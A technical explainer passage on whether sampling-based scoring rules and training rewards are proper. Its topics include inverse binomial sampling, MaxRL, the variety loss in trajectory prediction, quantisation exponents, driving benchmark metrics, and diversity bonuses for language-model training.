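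1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1)

or zero if the first draw matches. A match on the second draw costs 1, on the fourth 1.83, and on the hundred-and-first 5.19.

The sum includes the term 1/k exactly when the first k draws all miss, which happens with probability (1 − q_y)^k. The expected loss is the sum of (1 − q_y)^k / k, which equals −log q_y, so the rule is strictly proper.

This is the inverse binomial sampling of van Opheusden and colleagues. They credit de Groot (1959) with the proof that it is unbiased and show that no other unbiased estimator with this stopping rule has lower variance. Its advantage over a fixed number of draws grows with the size of the data set, because random errors partly cancel when added over many trials, while biases accumulate. In three model-fitting problems, it generally recovered the parameters with less error than fixed sampling with the same average number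 of draws.

The cost is the number of draws. Matching y takes 1/q_y draws on average, so an honest forecaster needs

Σ_y p_y × (1/p_y)

draws, which is simply the number of outcomes it considers possible. A question with a million possible answers takes a million draws on average, even if one answer is almost certain. If the forecaster gives no chance to an outcome that occurs, the drawing never ends, which corresponds to the log score's infinite penalty.

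A randomised version needs far fewer draws. It chooses k with probability 1/(k(k + 1)), draws up to k samples, and gives a loss of k + 1 if none of them matches the outcome y. The expected loss is again −log q_y, because the k + 1 cancels, leaving (1 − q_y)^k / k for each k. Drawing can stop at the first match, so the average number of draws is −log q_y / (1 − q_y). For q_y = 0.01 this is 4.7 draws instead of 100, but the standard deviation of the loss rises from 1.3 to 9.1. Aznag and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off between samples and variance.

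### Charging for the number of guesses

Using K, the number of draws the forecaster needed, as the loss is simpler but not proper. The expected loss is Σ_y p_y / q_y, and raising q_i reduces it at the rate p_i / q_i². The expected loss is smallest when these rates are equal, so the best q_i is proportional to the square root of p_i. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) proves the same result with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

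For the belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the best sampling distribution is (0.415, 0.322, 0.263), which needs 2.90 draws on average. Honest sampling and sampling the three outcomes equally often both need 3. The incentive to misreport is small, but it always favors flatter samples. For a yes/no belief of 0.9, the best sampling probability is 0.75, the same as under pass@3.

The loss K is also a sum of failure terms. It equals 1, plus 1 for every k at which the first k draws have all missed. K therefore gives every k the same weight, whereas a proper loss would weight each k by 1/k. The extra weight on long runs of failures rewards sampling rare outcomes more often.

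The square-root rule comes from research on guessing. *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?* (Kumar, Sunny and colleagues, 2020) credits it to Sundaresan and calls it surprising that the best distribution is not the true one. The paper also describes work by Huleihel and others on charges that rise faster than K. If the charge is K(K + 1)/2, for instance, the best probabilities are proportional to the cube roots of the true probabilities, so the samples are flatter still. William Press proposed square-root sampling for security screening in 2009, because officers who choose people in proportion to their estimated risk, and may pick the same person twice, waste searches on innocent people who look risky.

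A guesser who remembers earlier guesses would never repeat one. Trying the three outcomes from most to least probable takes only 1.7 guesses on average, but reveals only their order. If the guesser instead samples by the square-root rule, anyone who knows the rule can recover the belief by squaring the sampling frequencies and rescaling them to add up to 1.

### Training on a truncated sum

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the 1/k series to language models and other systems trained on checkable tasks. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability s on one attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises s, which is equivalent to keeping only the first term of the series. The paper's method, MaxRL, keeps the first T terms and maximises

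−Σ_{k=1}^{T} (1 − s)^k / k

With T = 1 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and as T grows it approaches log s.

MaxRL differs from ordinary training only in its divisor. In both, the model makes N attempts at a problem, and each attempt has a gradient, the change in the model's parameters that would make that attempt more likely. Ordinary training adds up the gradients of the successful attempts and divides by N. MaxRL divides the same sum by the number of successes, and makes no update if there are none.

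This small change produces exactly the truncated objective with T = N. When at least one attempt succeeds, the average gradient of the successes has an expectation equal to the gradient of log s, or 1/s times the gradient of s. At least one success occurs with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. The expected update is therefore the gradient of s multiplied by

[1 − (1 − s)^N] / s = 1 + (1 − s) + … + (1 − s)^(N−1)

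which is the slope of the first N terms of the series.

With 16 attempts, the multiplier is about 2 for a problem the model solves half the time and 14.9 for one it solves 1% of the time. Under the full log objective, they would be 2 and 100. Extra attempts in ordinary training only make the estimate less noisy, while in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to the log score. In practice, the method subtracts a baseline to reduce noise and skips problems with no successes, which changes the truncation to T = N − 1.

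### What truncation does to a forecaster

The truncated sum is a finite mixture of coverage rewards, so it can't be proper for three or more outcomes. Its main fault is that it can make rare outcomes disappear from the samples. On a question with an uncertain outcome, raising q_i increases the expected reward at the rate

p_i [1 − (1 − q_i)^T] / q_i

which equals T p_i when q_i is zero. As with a single k, all the outcomes sampled at the best q have the same rate, here called λ, and the forecaster leaves out any outcome for which T p_i is no higher than λ.

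Multiplying each rate by q_i and adding the results shows that λ is the chance that at least one of T samples matches the outcome. The forecaster therefore drops exactly those outcomes whose probability is at most λ/T. Since λ cannot exceed 1, the forecaster never drops an outcome more probable than 1/T. On a yes/no question, the forecaster drops the less likely answer if that answer's probability is at most 1/(T + 1). The table shows how often the forecaster should sample that answer.

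| Belief in the less likely answer | T = 1 | T = 4 | T = 16 | T = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.205 | 0.299 | 0.300 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.072 | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |

The distortion is negligible for outcomes much more probable than 1/T, but rare outcomes can together make up a large share of the forecast. Suppose one outcome has probability 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each. With T = 16, the forecaster does best by always naming the most probable outcome, even though it believes the others have a combined probability of 0.5.

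One extra draw is enough to remove the distortion. Take T + 1 independent draws from q, let D be the number of different outcomes among them, and pay the reward

R = −Σ_{k=1}^{T} (1/k) · 1[the first k draws all miss y] + D/(T + 1)

The expected value of D is Σ_i [1 − (1 − q_i)^(T+1)], so the second term adds (1 − q_i)^T to the rate for outcome i. Under honest sampling, the total rate is

1 − (1 − p_i)^T + (1 − p_i)^T = 1

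for every outcome. The expected reward is also strictly concave in q, so honest sampling is the only optimum. At T = 1, the expected value of R is half that of the two-draw quadratic reward. The bonus for each different outcome has to be exactly 1/(T + 1), because any other amount would again favour samples that were too sharp or too flat.

### Results on tasks with checkable answers

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* first tested its method, MaxRL, on recognising objects in photographs, where the log score can be computed exactly. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely matched training on the exact log score. Ordinary reinforcement learning made little progress because the model rarely guessed the right label at the start.

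The other experiments compare MaxRL with RLOO, which trains on expected reward, and GRPO, a widely used method that also divides by the standard deviation of each problem's rewards. On a million small mazes, a model trained by MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze outperformed one trained by RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 attempts outperformed GRPO with 128.

A second experiment trained a small language model for up to 50 passes through a fixed set of school mathematics problems. RLOO and GRPO reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly but overtook them after about 30 passes and was still improving at the end. Its coverage over many attempts also fell much less than theirs.

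The largest runs trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, using 16 attempts per problem. MaxRL had better coverage at large k than both GRPO and the original model in seven of eight comparisons (two models on four tests each). With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than GRPO for the same coverage, and its single-attempt accuracy was similar or better.

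The advantage may not carry over to every task. In *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) trained a model to write programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness, and also divided by the average reward. Early runs showed no large or consistent difference in final performance between this method and GRPO's normalisation. Yang notes that these runs were not a controlled comparison, and chose the MaxRL version for its mathematical properties.

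These experiments do not establish that the trained models would make calibrated forecasts. Most of the tasks have one right answer, and the mazes have a checker that accepts any valid path, so an ideal model would always succeed under any of these objectives. MaxRL kept a broad spread of success rates during training, while GRPO and RLOO pushed them towards 0 and 1, but the spread of success rates does not measure calibration on uncertain events.

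### Other weights and graded rewards

*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) places MaxRL in a larger family of objectives. The gradient of each untruncated objective is the gradient of s multiplied by s^(−γ), where the designer chooses γ ≥ 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning has γ = 0 and the log objective has γ = 1. As with MaxRL, a version truncated at the number of attempts has an unbiased estimator.

Zheng argues that γ = 1 is not always best for training. A larger γ gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves, but also makes the updates noisier. A limited training run might therefore improve a given measure more with a γ other than 1. The argument rests on a mathematical analysis of small training steps and a stylised example.

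Under the untruncated objective, honest forecasting (q = p) is optimal only at γ = 1. The best q makes p_i q_i^(−γ) equal for all outcomes, so q_i is proportional to p_i^(1/γ) for any γ above zero. At γ = 2, every pass@k has the same weight, which gives the square-root rule for the number of guesses. At γ = 1/2, the samples are too concentrated on the likely outcomes, and the belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) leads to (0.658, 0.237, 0.105). A value of γ that speeds up training on mathematics problems could therefore distort a model's forecasts.

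MaxRL requires each attempt to be either right or wrong. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. Each threshold τ defines a success, namely a reward above τ. Their objective is the average over all thresholds of the log-probability of success:

∫ log P(r > τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

Applying the 1/k series at each threshold turns this into the sum over k of (best-of-k − 1)/k, where best-of-k is the expected highest reward among k attempts.

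To estimate the gradient, the method divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the attempts that exceed it. If two attempts earn 0.2 and 0.6, they share the credit for thresholds up to 0.2, and the better one gets all the credit from 0.2 to 0.6, so their weights are 0.1 and 0.5. An attempt that does much better than the others therefore has more influence than its reward alone would give it.

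The benefits were greatest where good attempts were rare or a mediocre strategy was safe. In one experiment, a model rewrote slow computer programs and earned a reward equal to the speedup, or zero if the new program was wrong. Models trained by GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the original program, which guarantees a reward of about 1. The new method reached an average reward of 2.92, and the best of its 1,024 attempts gave an average speedup of 7.7 times, although more of its programs were wrong. In another experiment, models had to click on the right part of a screenshot. With the new method, a smaller model succeeded as often within 8 attempts as it did within 1,024 with RLOO, and a larger model needed only 4.

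Extending the score to graded rewards makes it improper, even without truncation. Suppose a forecaster thinks a runner is equally likely to finish first, second or third. A sample earns 1 if it is right, 0.5 if it is one place out and 0 if it is two places out. For thresholds below 0.5, an answer of "second" always succeeds, while "first" fails if the runner comes third. The best sampling distribution is about 28% first, 45% second and 28% third. Second place gets more samples than its one-third probability because it lies between the other two.

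## Rewarding the nearest of k numerical samples

For numerical outcomes, the natural counterpart of coverage within k is to score only the sample that comes closest. The mechanism draws x_1, …, x_N independently from q and charges the loss, to be minimised,

min_i ‖x_i − y‖

Researchers call this score the minimum-over-N loss or variety loss, where N is the number of draws (written k in the last two sections). Like coverage, it usually rewards sampling from something other than the true distribution. In one dimension, when N is large, the best density to sample from is proportional to the square root of the true density.

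### Predicting where people and cars will go

At a junction, a car may turn left or right. A model that makes one prediction and trains on squared error will predict the average of the two paths, which no driver would take. The minimum-over-N loss avoids this by scoring only the best of several predictions.

Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, trace the variety loss to work on generating three-dimensional point clouds. Social GAN, a 2018 model of pedestrian movement, applied it to path prediction, and many later papers used it to train and compare models. *A Novel Graph based Trajectory Predictor with Pseudo Oracle* (2020), for example, follows Social GAN in generating 20 paths per pedestrian and scoring only the one nearest to the path the person took, so the other 19 can go anywhere without affecting the score.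 The energy score, a strictly proper alternative, depends on every sample.

### The square-root theorem

Thiede and Brahma prove that if the true density p is smooth and outcomes lie in a finite range, then for large N the best density is approximately √p, rescaled to integrate to 1.

Their proof covers one dimension. Divide the range into small bins of width 2ε, and let p_b and q_b be the probabilities that the outcome and a sample fall in bin b. About N q_b samples land in the bin, spread almost evenly. If the outcome also lands there, the nearest sample is on average about ε/(N q_b) away. The expected loss is therefore roughly

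(ε/N) Σ_b p_b / q_b

Apart from the constant in front, this is the expected number of draws needed to match an outcome, so by the square-root rule for guessing, the best q_b is proportional to √p_b.

For example, suppose a forecaster believes that a car will stop somewhere on a one-kilometre road, with probability 0.9 in the first half and 0.1 in the second, and with every point within a half equally likely. The forecaster does best by putting only 75% of the N samples in the first half. The expected distance to the nearest sample is then 0.4/N kilometres, compared with 0.5/N for honest sampling. Putting more samples in the likely half shortens the distance there only slightly, because the gaps are already small.

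### Tests on simulated and recorded paths

Thiede and Brahma first checked the theorem without training a model. They drew 50,000 outcomes from a standard normal distribution and compared sets of 256 samples from densities proportional to p^a, for different values of a. Over 100 repetitions, the average distance from an outcome to the nearest sample was smallest at a = 0.5, within the precision of their search. For a standard normal distribution, an exponent of 0.5 means sampling with a standard deviation of √2 instead of 1. The best exponent fell as they increased N.

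In a second test, Thiede and Brahma checked whether training would find this optimum. They trained a small neural network to generate outcomes from one of two mixtures of normal distributions, depending on its input. Starting with N = 128 led to poor solutions, so they began with a small N and raised it gradually to 128. The learned distribution was too wide. Squaring its density and rescaling reduced its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true distribution (a measure of difference that is zero for identical distributions) from 0.1282 to 0.0191.

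A program can sample from the squared distribution without a formula for the density. It draws pairs of samples until both members of a pair fall in the same small bin, then keeps one of them. This works because the chance that both fall in bin b is q_b². In high dimensions, such pairs are too rare for the method to work.

The highway test used 45 minutes of recordings from a stretch of the I-80 about half a kilometre long. A model trained with N = 100 predicted each vehicle's position at three moments over 4.8 seconds. For each moment, Thiede and Brahma estimated the density of the predicted positions and searched for the power to which to raise it so that the recorded positions were most likely. The best powers were 1.88, 2.12 and 2.12, and the best single power for all three was 2.00, which would exactly undo a square root. On held-out data, this correction raised the average log-likelihood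 from about −5.5 to between −5.28 and −5.12.

Results for pedestrians were weaker. On one dataset, the best powers for Social GAN were 2.50 and 1.63 for the first two time steps. The correction failed from the third step onward and on harder datasets. Social GAN also trains on an adversarial loss, whose optimum is the true distribution, so the theorem doesn't directly predict what it should learn.

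### The exponent depends on the dimension

Thiede and Brahma note that their proof extends to any number of dimensions if the expected nearest distance shrinks locally like 1/N. On a plane it shrinks only like 1/√N, because quadrupling the number of samples halves the gaps between them.

The general case is easy to derive. Let outcomes have d dimensions, and let the loss be the nearest distance raised to a power r. For a small distance t, one draw lands within t of the outcome y with probability about q(y) v t^d, where v is the volume of a ball of radius 1. All N draws miss that ball with probability about exp(−N q(y) v t^d). Averaging over t gives

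E[min_i ‖x_i − y‖^r] ≈ c (N q(y))^(−r/d)

where c depends only on d and r. The expected loss is then proportional to ∫ p(y) q(y)^(−r/d) dy. Adding a little density at y lowers it at a rate proportional to p(y) q(y)^(−(d+r)/d). At the best q this rate is the same everywhere, so

q is proportional to p^(d/(d+r))

The table lists this exponent and the share of samples that should go to a region with probability 0.9 when an equally sized region has the remaining 0.1.

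| Dimensions | Exponent, distance (r = 1) | Share | Exponent, squared distance (r = 2) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The square root is correct only when r equals d, as with plain distance on a line or squared distance on a plane. As the number of dimensions d grows, the exponent approaches 1, so the loss comes closer to rewarding honest reports, provided N is large enough for the approximation to hold.

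The same exponent appears in the theory of quantisation, which studies how to represent a distribution by N points. Zador's theorem concerns points placed jointly in the best possible way. As N grows, the density of these points becomes proportional to p^(d/(d+r)), according to *Optimal random quantisers for spherically symmetric distributions* (Pronzato and Zhigljavsky, 2026). Optimal placement and independent draws share the exponent because their errors depend on the local density in the same way. Careful placement only makes the constant c smaller. The first rigorous proof of Zador's theorem used random points, according to *Quadratic optimal functional quantization of stochastic processes and numerical applications* (2007). The theorem holds for every r above 0 (*Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences*, 2026).

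*The power of random information for numerical approximation and integration* (2022) credits Cohort and Yukich with precise limit theorems for independent draws. *Optimal Quantization via Dynamics* (2018) cites a theorem in Graf and Luschgy's book on quantisation that sampling from the true distribution is optimal in the limit only if that distribution is uniform. This agrees with the formula, since a constant density raised to a power is still constant.

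The derivation also needs a condition on unlikely outcomes. *Constructive quantization* (2011) describes another theorem from the book, that the limiting formula for random points holds only if the rescaled nearest distances are uniformly integrable. Roughly, rare outcomes far from every sample must not dominate the average. A normal distribution in one dimension breaks this condition under honest sampling. When q = p, the ratio p/q is 1 everywhere, so ∫ p/q over the whole line is infinite and the expected nearest distance shrinks more slowly than 1/N. Sampling from a density proportional to √p makes the integral finite.

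### A simulation that disagrees

Thiede and Brahma repeated their search with a ten-dimensional normal distribution. They report that the best exponent was close to 0.5 even for small N, and call this surprising. The scaling formula gives 10/11, or about 0.91, for large N.

A small N should push the exponent the other way, so it does not explain the difference. With few samples in many dimensions, nearly all outcomes are far from every sample, and samples kept near the centre do better. For a standard normal in ten dimensions and 256 samples, an approximate calculation gives an average nearest distance of about 2.4 at exponent 0.5 and 2.1 for honest sampling. Samples drawn from a distribution somewhat narrower than the true one do slightly better still. Pronzato and Zhigljavsky also find that, with 2^d samples, the spread of the best normal distribution appears to approach about 0.87 times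 the true spread as d grows. The reported exponent therefore conflicts with both the large-N theory and the calculations for moderate N.

Pronzato and Zhigljavsky stress that Zador's limit can be a poor guide when there are many dimensions, because reaching it takes an enormous number of samples. When outcomes are spread evenly through an eight-dimensional ball, honest sampling is best in the limit. But with 1,000 samples and squared distance, the best independent draws come from two concentric spheres, and honest sampling has a loss nearly 8% higher.

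The effect is much stronger with the sample sizes used in path prediction. Twelve future positions on the ground make 24 numbers. If the outcomes had no preferred direction in those 24 dimensions, 20 samples would lie only about 38% as far from the centre as a typical outcome, according to Pronzato and Zhigljavsky's exact formula for squared distance and samples on a sphere. Real paths vary along far fewer than 24 directions, because a person's position at one moment largely determines the next.

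The three positions in the highway test make six numbers, for which the formula gives an exponent of 6/7 and a correcting power of about 1.17 rather than 2. A power of 2 would fit if most of the uncertainty were about a single quantity, such as speed. But any excess spread, whether from an imperfect model or from smoothing the predicted positions into a density, would also favour a power above 1. The highway test therefore shows that the predictions were too wide, but not that the loss was the only cause.

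### Fixed hypotheses instead of independent draws

A model can also produce N fixed predictions, called hypotheses, for each input. Winner-takes-all training corrects only the hypothesis nearest to the outcome. The loss formula is unchanged, but each hypothesis can now cover a different range of outcomes. For a standard normal outcome and squared distance, the best two hypotheses are at −0.80 and 0.80. Two independent draws from those values, with equal probability, would be the same half the time.

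*Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (Letzelter, Perera and colleagues, 2024) explains that after training with squared distance, each hypothesis is the average of the outcomes in its cell, the region of outcomes nearest to it. The hypotheses give the average of each cell but not its probability. In the road example, with squared distance and many hypotheses, Zador's theorem would place about 68% of them in the half that has 90% of the probability, so someone who counted hypotheses as if they were samples would understate the chance of that half.

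The remedy is to train extra outputs that estimate the probability of each cell. Each output is trained with the log loss on whether its hypothesis will be the nearest, so its best value is the true probability of the cell. Letzelter and colleagues then spread each cell's probability over the region around its hypothesis. They prove that, if training reaches the best solution, the resulting distribution converges to the true one as the number of hypotheses grows. In an experiment on locating sounds, the mean squared distance to the nearest point was a little over a third as large with 25 hypotheses as with a fixed grid of 25 points.

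The added log loss rewards honest cell probabilities for any given set of hypotheses, but it would not make the combined loss incentive-compatible for a forecaster who chooses both the hypotheses and the probabilities. Such a forecaster could make the yes/no questions easier by moving all but one hypothesis so far away that they are never nearest to the outcome. That would increase the distance loss, so whether the move lowers the total loss depends on the weights of the two terms. Winner-takes-all training also has practical problems, including sensitivity to where the hypotheses start.

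### What driving benchmarks add

In two widely used benchmarks for self-driving research, Argoverse 2 and Waymo's motion prediction challenge, forecasters submit up to six future paths for a road user, each with a stated probability or confidence. Both benchmarks measure the average error along the nearest path, the error at its end point, and the miss rate. The miss rate measures coverage within k with a tolerance, as the share of cases in which no path comes close enough. None of these depends on the stated probabilities, so the benchmarks also include measures that do.

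Argoverse 2 adds (1 − π)² to the end-point error, where π is the probability stated for the path that ends nearest to the truth. This looks like a Brier loss but leaves out the probabilities of the other paths. If path i has a chance P_i of being the nearest, the expected penalty is

Σ_i P_i (1 − π_i)²

This penalty has the same form as the chance that two independent draws both miss the outcome, so it is proper with two paths but not with three or more. Suppose the six paths have chances of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 of being nearest. The stated probabilities that minimize the expected penalty are 2/3 and 1/3 for the first two paths and zero for the other four, even though one of those four will be nearest 40% of the time.

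Adding the squares of the other five probabilities would give the full Brier loss and make honest probabilities the unique optimum for a fixed set of paths. The forecaster would still choose the paths partly to reduce the distance and partly to make the nearest one predictable. Six paths with probabilities also don't show how outcomes are spread around each path.

Waymo's challenge uses the confidences in a measure called mean average precision, which is higher when predictions with higher confidence are more often correct. The measure depends only on the order of the confidences, so squaring them all would leave the score unchanged. It therefore can't be strictly proper.

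Thiede and Brahma recommend reporting the log-likelihood of the true position at each time step alongside the nearest distance, as a more direct test, using a density estimated from many samples. If the estimate were exact, this score would be strictly proper for the position at each step, but it would not detect errors in how the steps fit together. A model could have the right distribution of positions at every step and still join the start of a left turn to the end of a right turn. The nearest distance along the whole path catches some of these errors, but optimising it as well would bring back the distortion it causes.

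In Waymo's separate challenge for simulated traffic, entrants submit 32 versions of the next eight seconds of a scene. For features such as speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest object, Waymo estimates a distribution from the simulations and finds the likelihood of the recorded value. It averages the log-likelihoods over time, converts the average back to a likelihood, and averages these likelihoods over scenes to get a realism score. Higher scores are better.

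Converting the log-likelihoods into a realism score changes which probability the forecaster should state. Suppose that each of n time steps has an independent yes/no event with a chance of 0.7, and that the forecaster states one probability for all of them. The best log-odds to state are the true log-odds multiplied by n/(n − 1), which gives a probability of 0.845 with two steps, 0.72 with ten and 0.70 with eighty. But if a single event, such as a decision to turn, settles all the steps, the realism score is the probability given to what happened. This is the linear rule, under which the forecaster scores best on average by claiming certainty. Averaging the log-likelihoods over scenes without converting them would remove this fault, though 32 simulations would still give a biased estimate of the log score.

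## Rewarding diverse samples

If samples are rewarded only for matching the outcome, a forecaster does best by giving its most likely answer every time. Rewarding variety as well can counter this. Researchers who train language models often do so, because training on correctness alone tends to make a model's answers more alike. But a forecaster who is 90% sure of rain should predict rain in most of its samples, and a large enough bonus for variety would discourage that. Whether the combined reward is proper depends on the size of the bonus and how variety is measured.

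### Why the bonus must be one half

Draw x_1 and x_2 independently from q, and pay the reward

R = 1[x_1 = y] + β · 1[x_1 ≠ x_2]

where β sets the size of the bonus. The two draws differ with probability 1 − Σ_i q_i², so a forecaster with belief p expects

Σ_i p_i q_i + β(1 − Σ_i q_i²)

Raising q_i changes this at the rate p_i − 2βq_i. At the best q the rate is the same for every outcome the forecaster samples. If it samples all m outcomes, the probabilities add up to 1 only when

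q_i = 1/m + (p_i − 1/m)/(2β)

The best q therefore lies on the line from an even spread through the belief p, at 1/(2β) times p's distance from the even spread. It equals p only if β = 1/2 or p is itself even. The table shows the best q for p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

| β | Best q |
|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | (1, 0, 0) |
| 0.15 | (0.833, 0.167, 0) |
| 0.25 | (0.667, 0.267, 0.067) |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
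| 1 | (0.417, 0.317, 0.267) |

(Once β falls to 0.2, the forecaster drops the third outcome, and the formula applies only to larger values.)

At β = 1/2, the diversity bonus makes the reward proper, because the expected reward is then half that of the two-draw quadratic reward, plus a constant. Adding a further bonus of 0.1 for differing draws to the two-draw reward would make it improper, and the best q would be (0.485, 0.303, 0.212). The same happens with any smooth, strictly proper score. The expected score is flat at its peak, so a small misreport of size ε lowers it by only about ε², while a bonus that rises with variety can increase by an amount proportional to ε. Some misreport therefore raises the total expected reward, unless the bonus is also flat at the truthful report.

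A large bonus also rewards including answers that the forecaster knows to be impossible. At β = 1, each of these answers gets a 1/(2m) share of the samples. If the three outcomes above come with 97 impossible answers, the impossible ones take up 48.5% of the samples at β = 1 and none at β = 1/2.

### Entropy and distinct answers

Shannon entropy, −Σ_i q_i log q_i, is a common alternative measure of variety. Adding β times the entropy to the reward for a match makes the best q_i proportional to exp(p_i/β). No single value of β makes q equal to p for every belief. On a yes/no question, the best report is honest only if β is 0.47 for a belief of 0.7, 0.36 for 0.9 and 0.21 for 0.99.

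With β = 1/3 and only three answers, the belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) leads to sample proportions of (0.511, 0.281, 0.208), which looks close enough for practical use. Impossible answers also get a share of the samples, because exp(0) is 1. If 97 impossible answers are added to these three, they make up 92% of the samples.

Rewarding entropy does work when accuracy is measured logarithmically. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) trains a model that answers questions about images by giving a probability to each option. In the notation used here, the reward for a sampled answer x is log p_x − log q_x, where p is a known target distribution. The average of −log q_x is the entropy of q, and the expected reward is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, so the expected reward is highest only when q = p. The reward log p_x alone favours putting all the probability on the option with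 the largest target probability. In pilot runs with that reward, the model gave some merged options ("A or B") between 3.7 and 5.2 times the total probability it gave their members separately.

This remedy works only if the payment can depend on the target itself. If the payment for a sample x can depend only on the observed outcome, the best q_x with an entropy bonus is proportional to exp(r_x/β), where r_x is the expected payment for x. This is positive whenever the payments are finite, so even an impossible outcome gets some samples.

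Another natural bonus pays β for each distinct answer among k draws, on top of coverage within k. Each outcome that appears among the draws earns p_i on average through coverage and β through the bonus, so the expected reward is

Σ_i (p_i + β)[1 − (1 − q_i)^k]

The forecaster thus behaves as if β had been added to every outcome's probability. With k = 2 and β = 0.1, a forecaster who believes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) should sample from (0.556, 0.333, 0.111). This is closer to the belief than (0.613, 0.355, 0.032), the best choice without the bonus. On yes/no questions, coverage within two draws was already strictly proper, so the same bonus moves the samples away from the belief, and a forecaster who believes 0.9 should sample at 0.833. A bonus for distinct answers makes honest sampling optimal only when it adds exactly what is missing from the accuracy part, as it did for the truncated log score.

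### Accuracy and diversity need the same measure

Matches and collisions both treat answers as either identical or different. More generally, let A(x, y) measure how well a sample fits the outcome, let B(x_1, x_2) be a symmetric measure of how similar two samples are, and pay

R = A(x_1, y) − β · B(x_1, x_2)

Raising q_i changes the expected reward at the rate

Σ_j p_j A(i, j) − 2β Σ_j q_j B(i, j)

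Honest sampling can be optimal for every belief only if these rates are equal for all i whenever q = p. This requires A(i, j) to equal 2βB(i, j) plus a term that depends only on the outcome j. That term has no effect on which samples the forecaster should report. If accuracy and diversity use the same similarity measure, the diversity term must have half the weight of the accuracy term. The result is a kernel score, which is strictly proper if the measure meets the condition given earlier.

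In the earlier example, the runner is equally likely to finish first, second or third. An exact measure gives 1 for the same place and 0 otherwise, while the graded measure gives 0.5 instead of 0 for neighbouring places. The table shows the best sampling distribution with β = 1/2.

| Accuracy measure | Diversity measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact | exact | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
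| graded | graded | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| graded | exact | 0.278 | 0.444 | 0.278 |
| exact | graded | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the forecaster never samples "second" because that answer resembles both of the others and so receives the largest similarity penalty. Rewards for language models can easily have this fault, since one program may check whether an answer is correct while another measures how similar two answers are.

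### Paying correctness minus confidence

Several recent training methods follow the half-weight rule, although their formulas seem to charge the full weight. They come from work on typed decision models, which receive a question with a fixed set of options and compute a probability for each option without writing any text. In one version, the model samples an option a from its own distribution q and receives the reward

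1[a = y] − q_a

A confident wrong answer therefore costs more than a hesitant one, and a correct answer earns more if the model had thought it unlikely.

Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, credit this reward to an open-source project, eve-rlcd, and give a short proof that it trains honest probabilities. Reinforcement learning multiplies each reward by the sampled answer's gradient, ∇ log q_a, so the average update is

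Σ_a q_a (1[a = y] − q_a) ∇ log q_a = Σ_a (1[a = y] − q_a) ∇q_a = −½ ∇ Σ_a (q_a − 1[a = y])²

The last sum is the Brier loss, so on average each update reduces that loss, at half the rate of direct training on it.

The penalty q_a has full weight here because training treats the reward as fixed. Lowering q_a also lowers the penalty on every later sample of a, but the update doesn't include this effect. Including it would double the penalty from q_a to 2q_a, which is the slope of Σ_a q_a². Giving the penalty full weight on each sample during training is therefore equivalent to giving Σ_a q_a² half weight in a score.

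The difference matters if a forecaster can work out its own best policy. Its total expected payment is Σ_a p_a q_a − Σ_a q_a², which is the β = 1 reward less a constant, so it would flatten its samples as it would under that reward. The formula is therefore improper as a payment to a strategic forecaster, though it is still sound as a training signal.

Antunes and colleagues, who work on routing court documents to the right office, also explain that sampling is useful when the only feedback is whether the chosen option was correct, because the reward needs nothing more. For example, sending a document to one office reveals whether that office was right, but not which other office would have been. If the correct option is known, training directly on the Brier loss has the same optimum without the noise from sampling, so they use direct scoring.

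*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) compared the two kinds of training. Its model passes the input through the same layers eight times and gives option probabilities after every pass. After 200 steps of ordinary supervised training, one version sampled 32 answers per question at each pass and learned from correctness minus confidence. The other continued with a sum of the log and Brier losses. The results after the eighth pass, on 10,027 test questions with three training runs per version, were as follows.

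| Measure | Supervised loss | Correctness minus confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.076 |
| Confident answers to unanswerable questions | 17.5% | 21.6% |

The difference in accuracy was within the margin of error. Calibration error was lower in all three runs, but the model was worse at identifying questions with no supported answer. The supervised loss included a log term, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling.

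### Subtracting the group's average

Training methods usually sample a group of G answers and subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which reduces noise. The average includes the answer's own reward, so the subtraction cancels part of the signal. When the reward is correctness minus confidence, the average update is multiplied by (G − 1)/G, which is 31/32 in Gan and colleagues' experiment. This does not change the direction of the update or the optimum.

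Such a factor can matter when the reward is only one of several terms. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) analyses a related method that adds random noise to a model's outputs and rewards each noisy distribution with proper scores. With four noise draws per question, the factor is 3/4. The method also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This standard deviation shrinks as training reduces the noise from 0.4 to 0.1, so the reward term grows to roughly four times its initial size. Because the supervised loss keeps a fixed weight, the noisier reward term gradually dominates.

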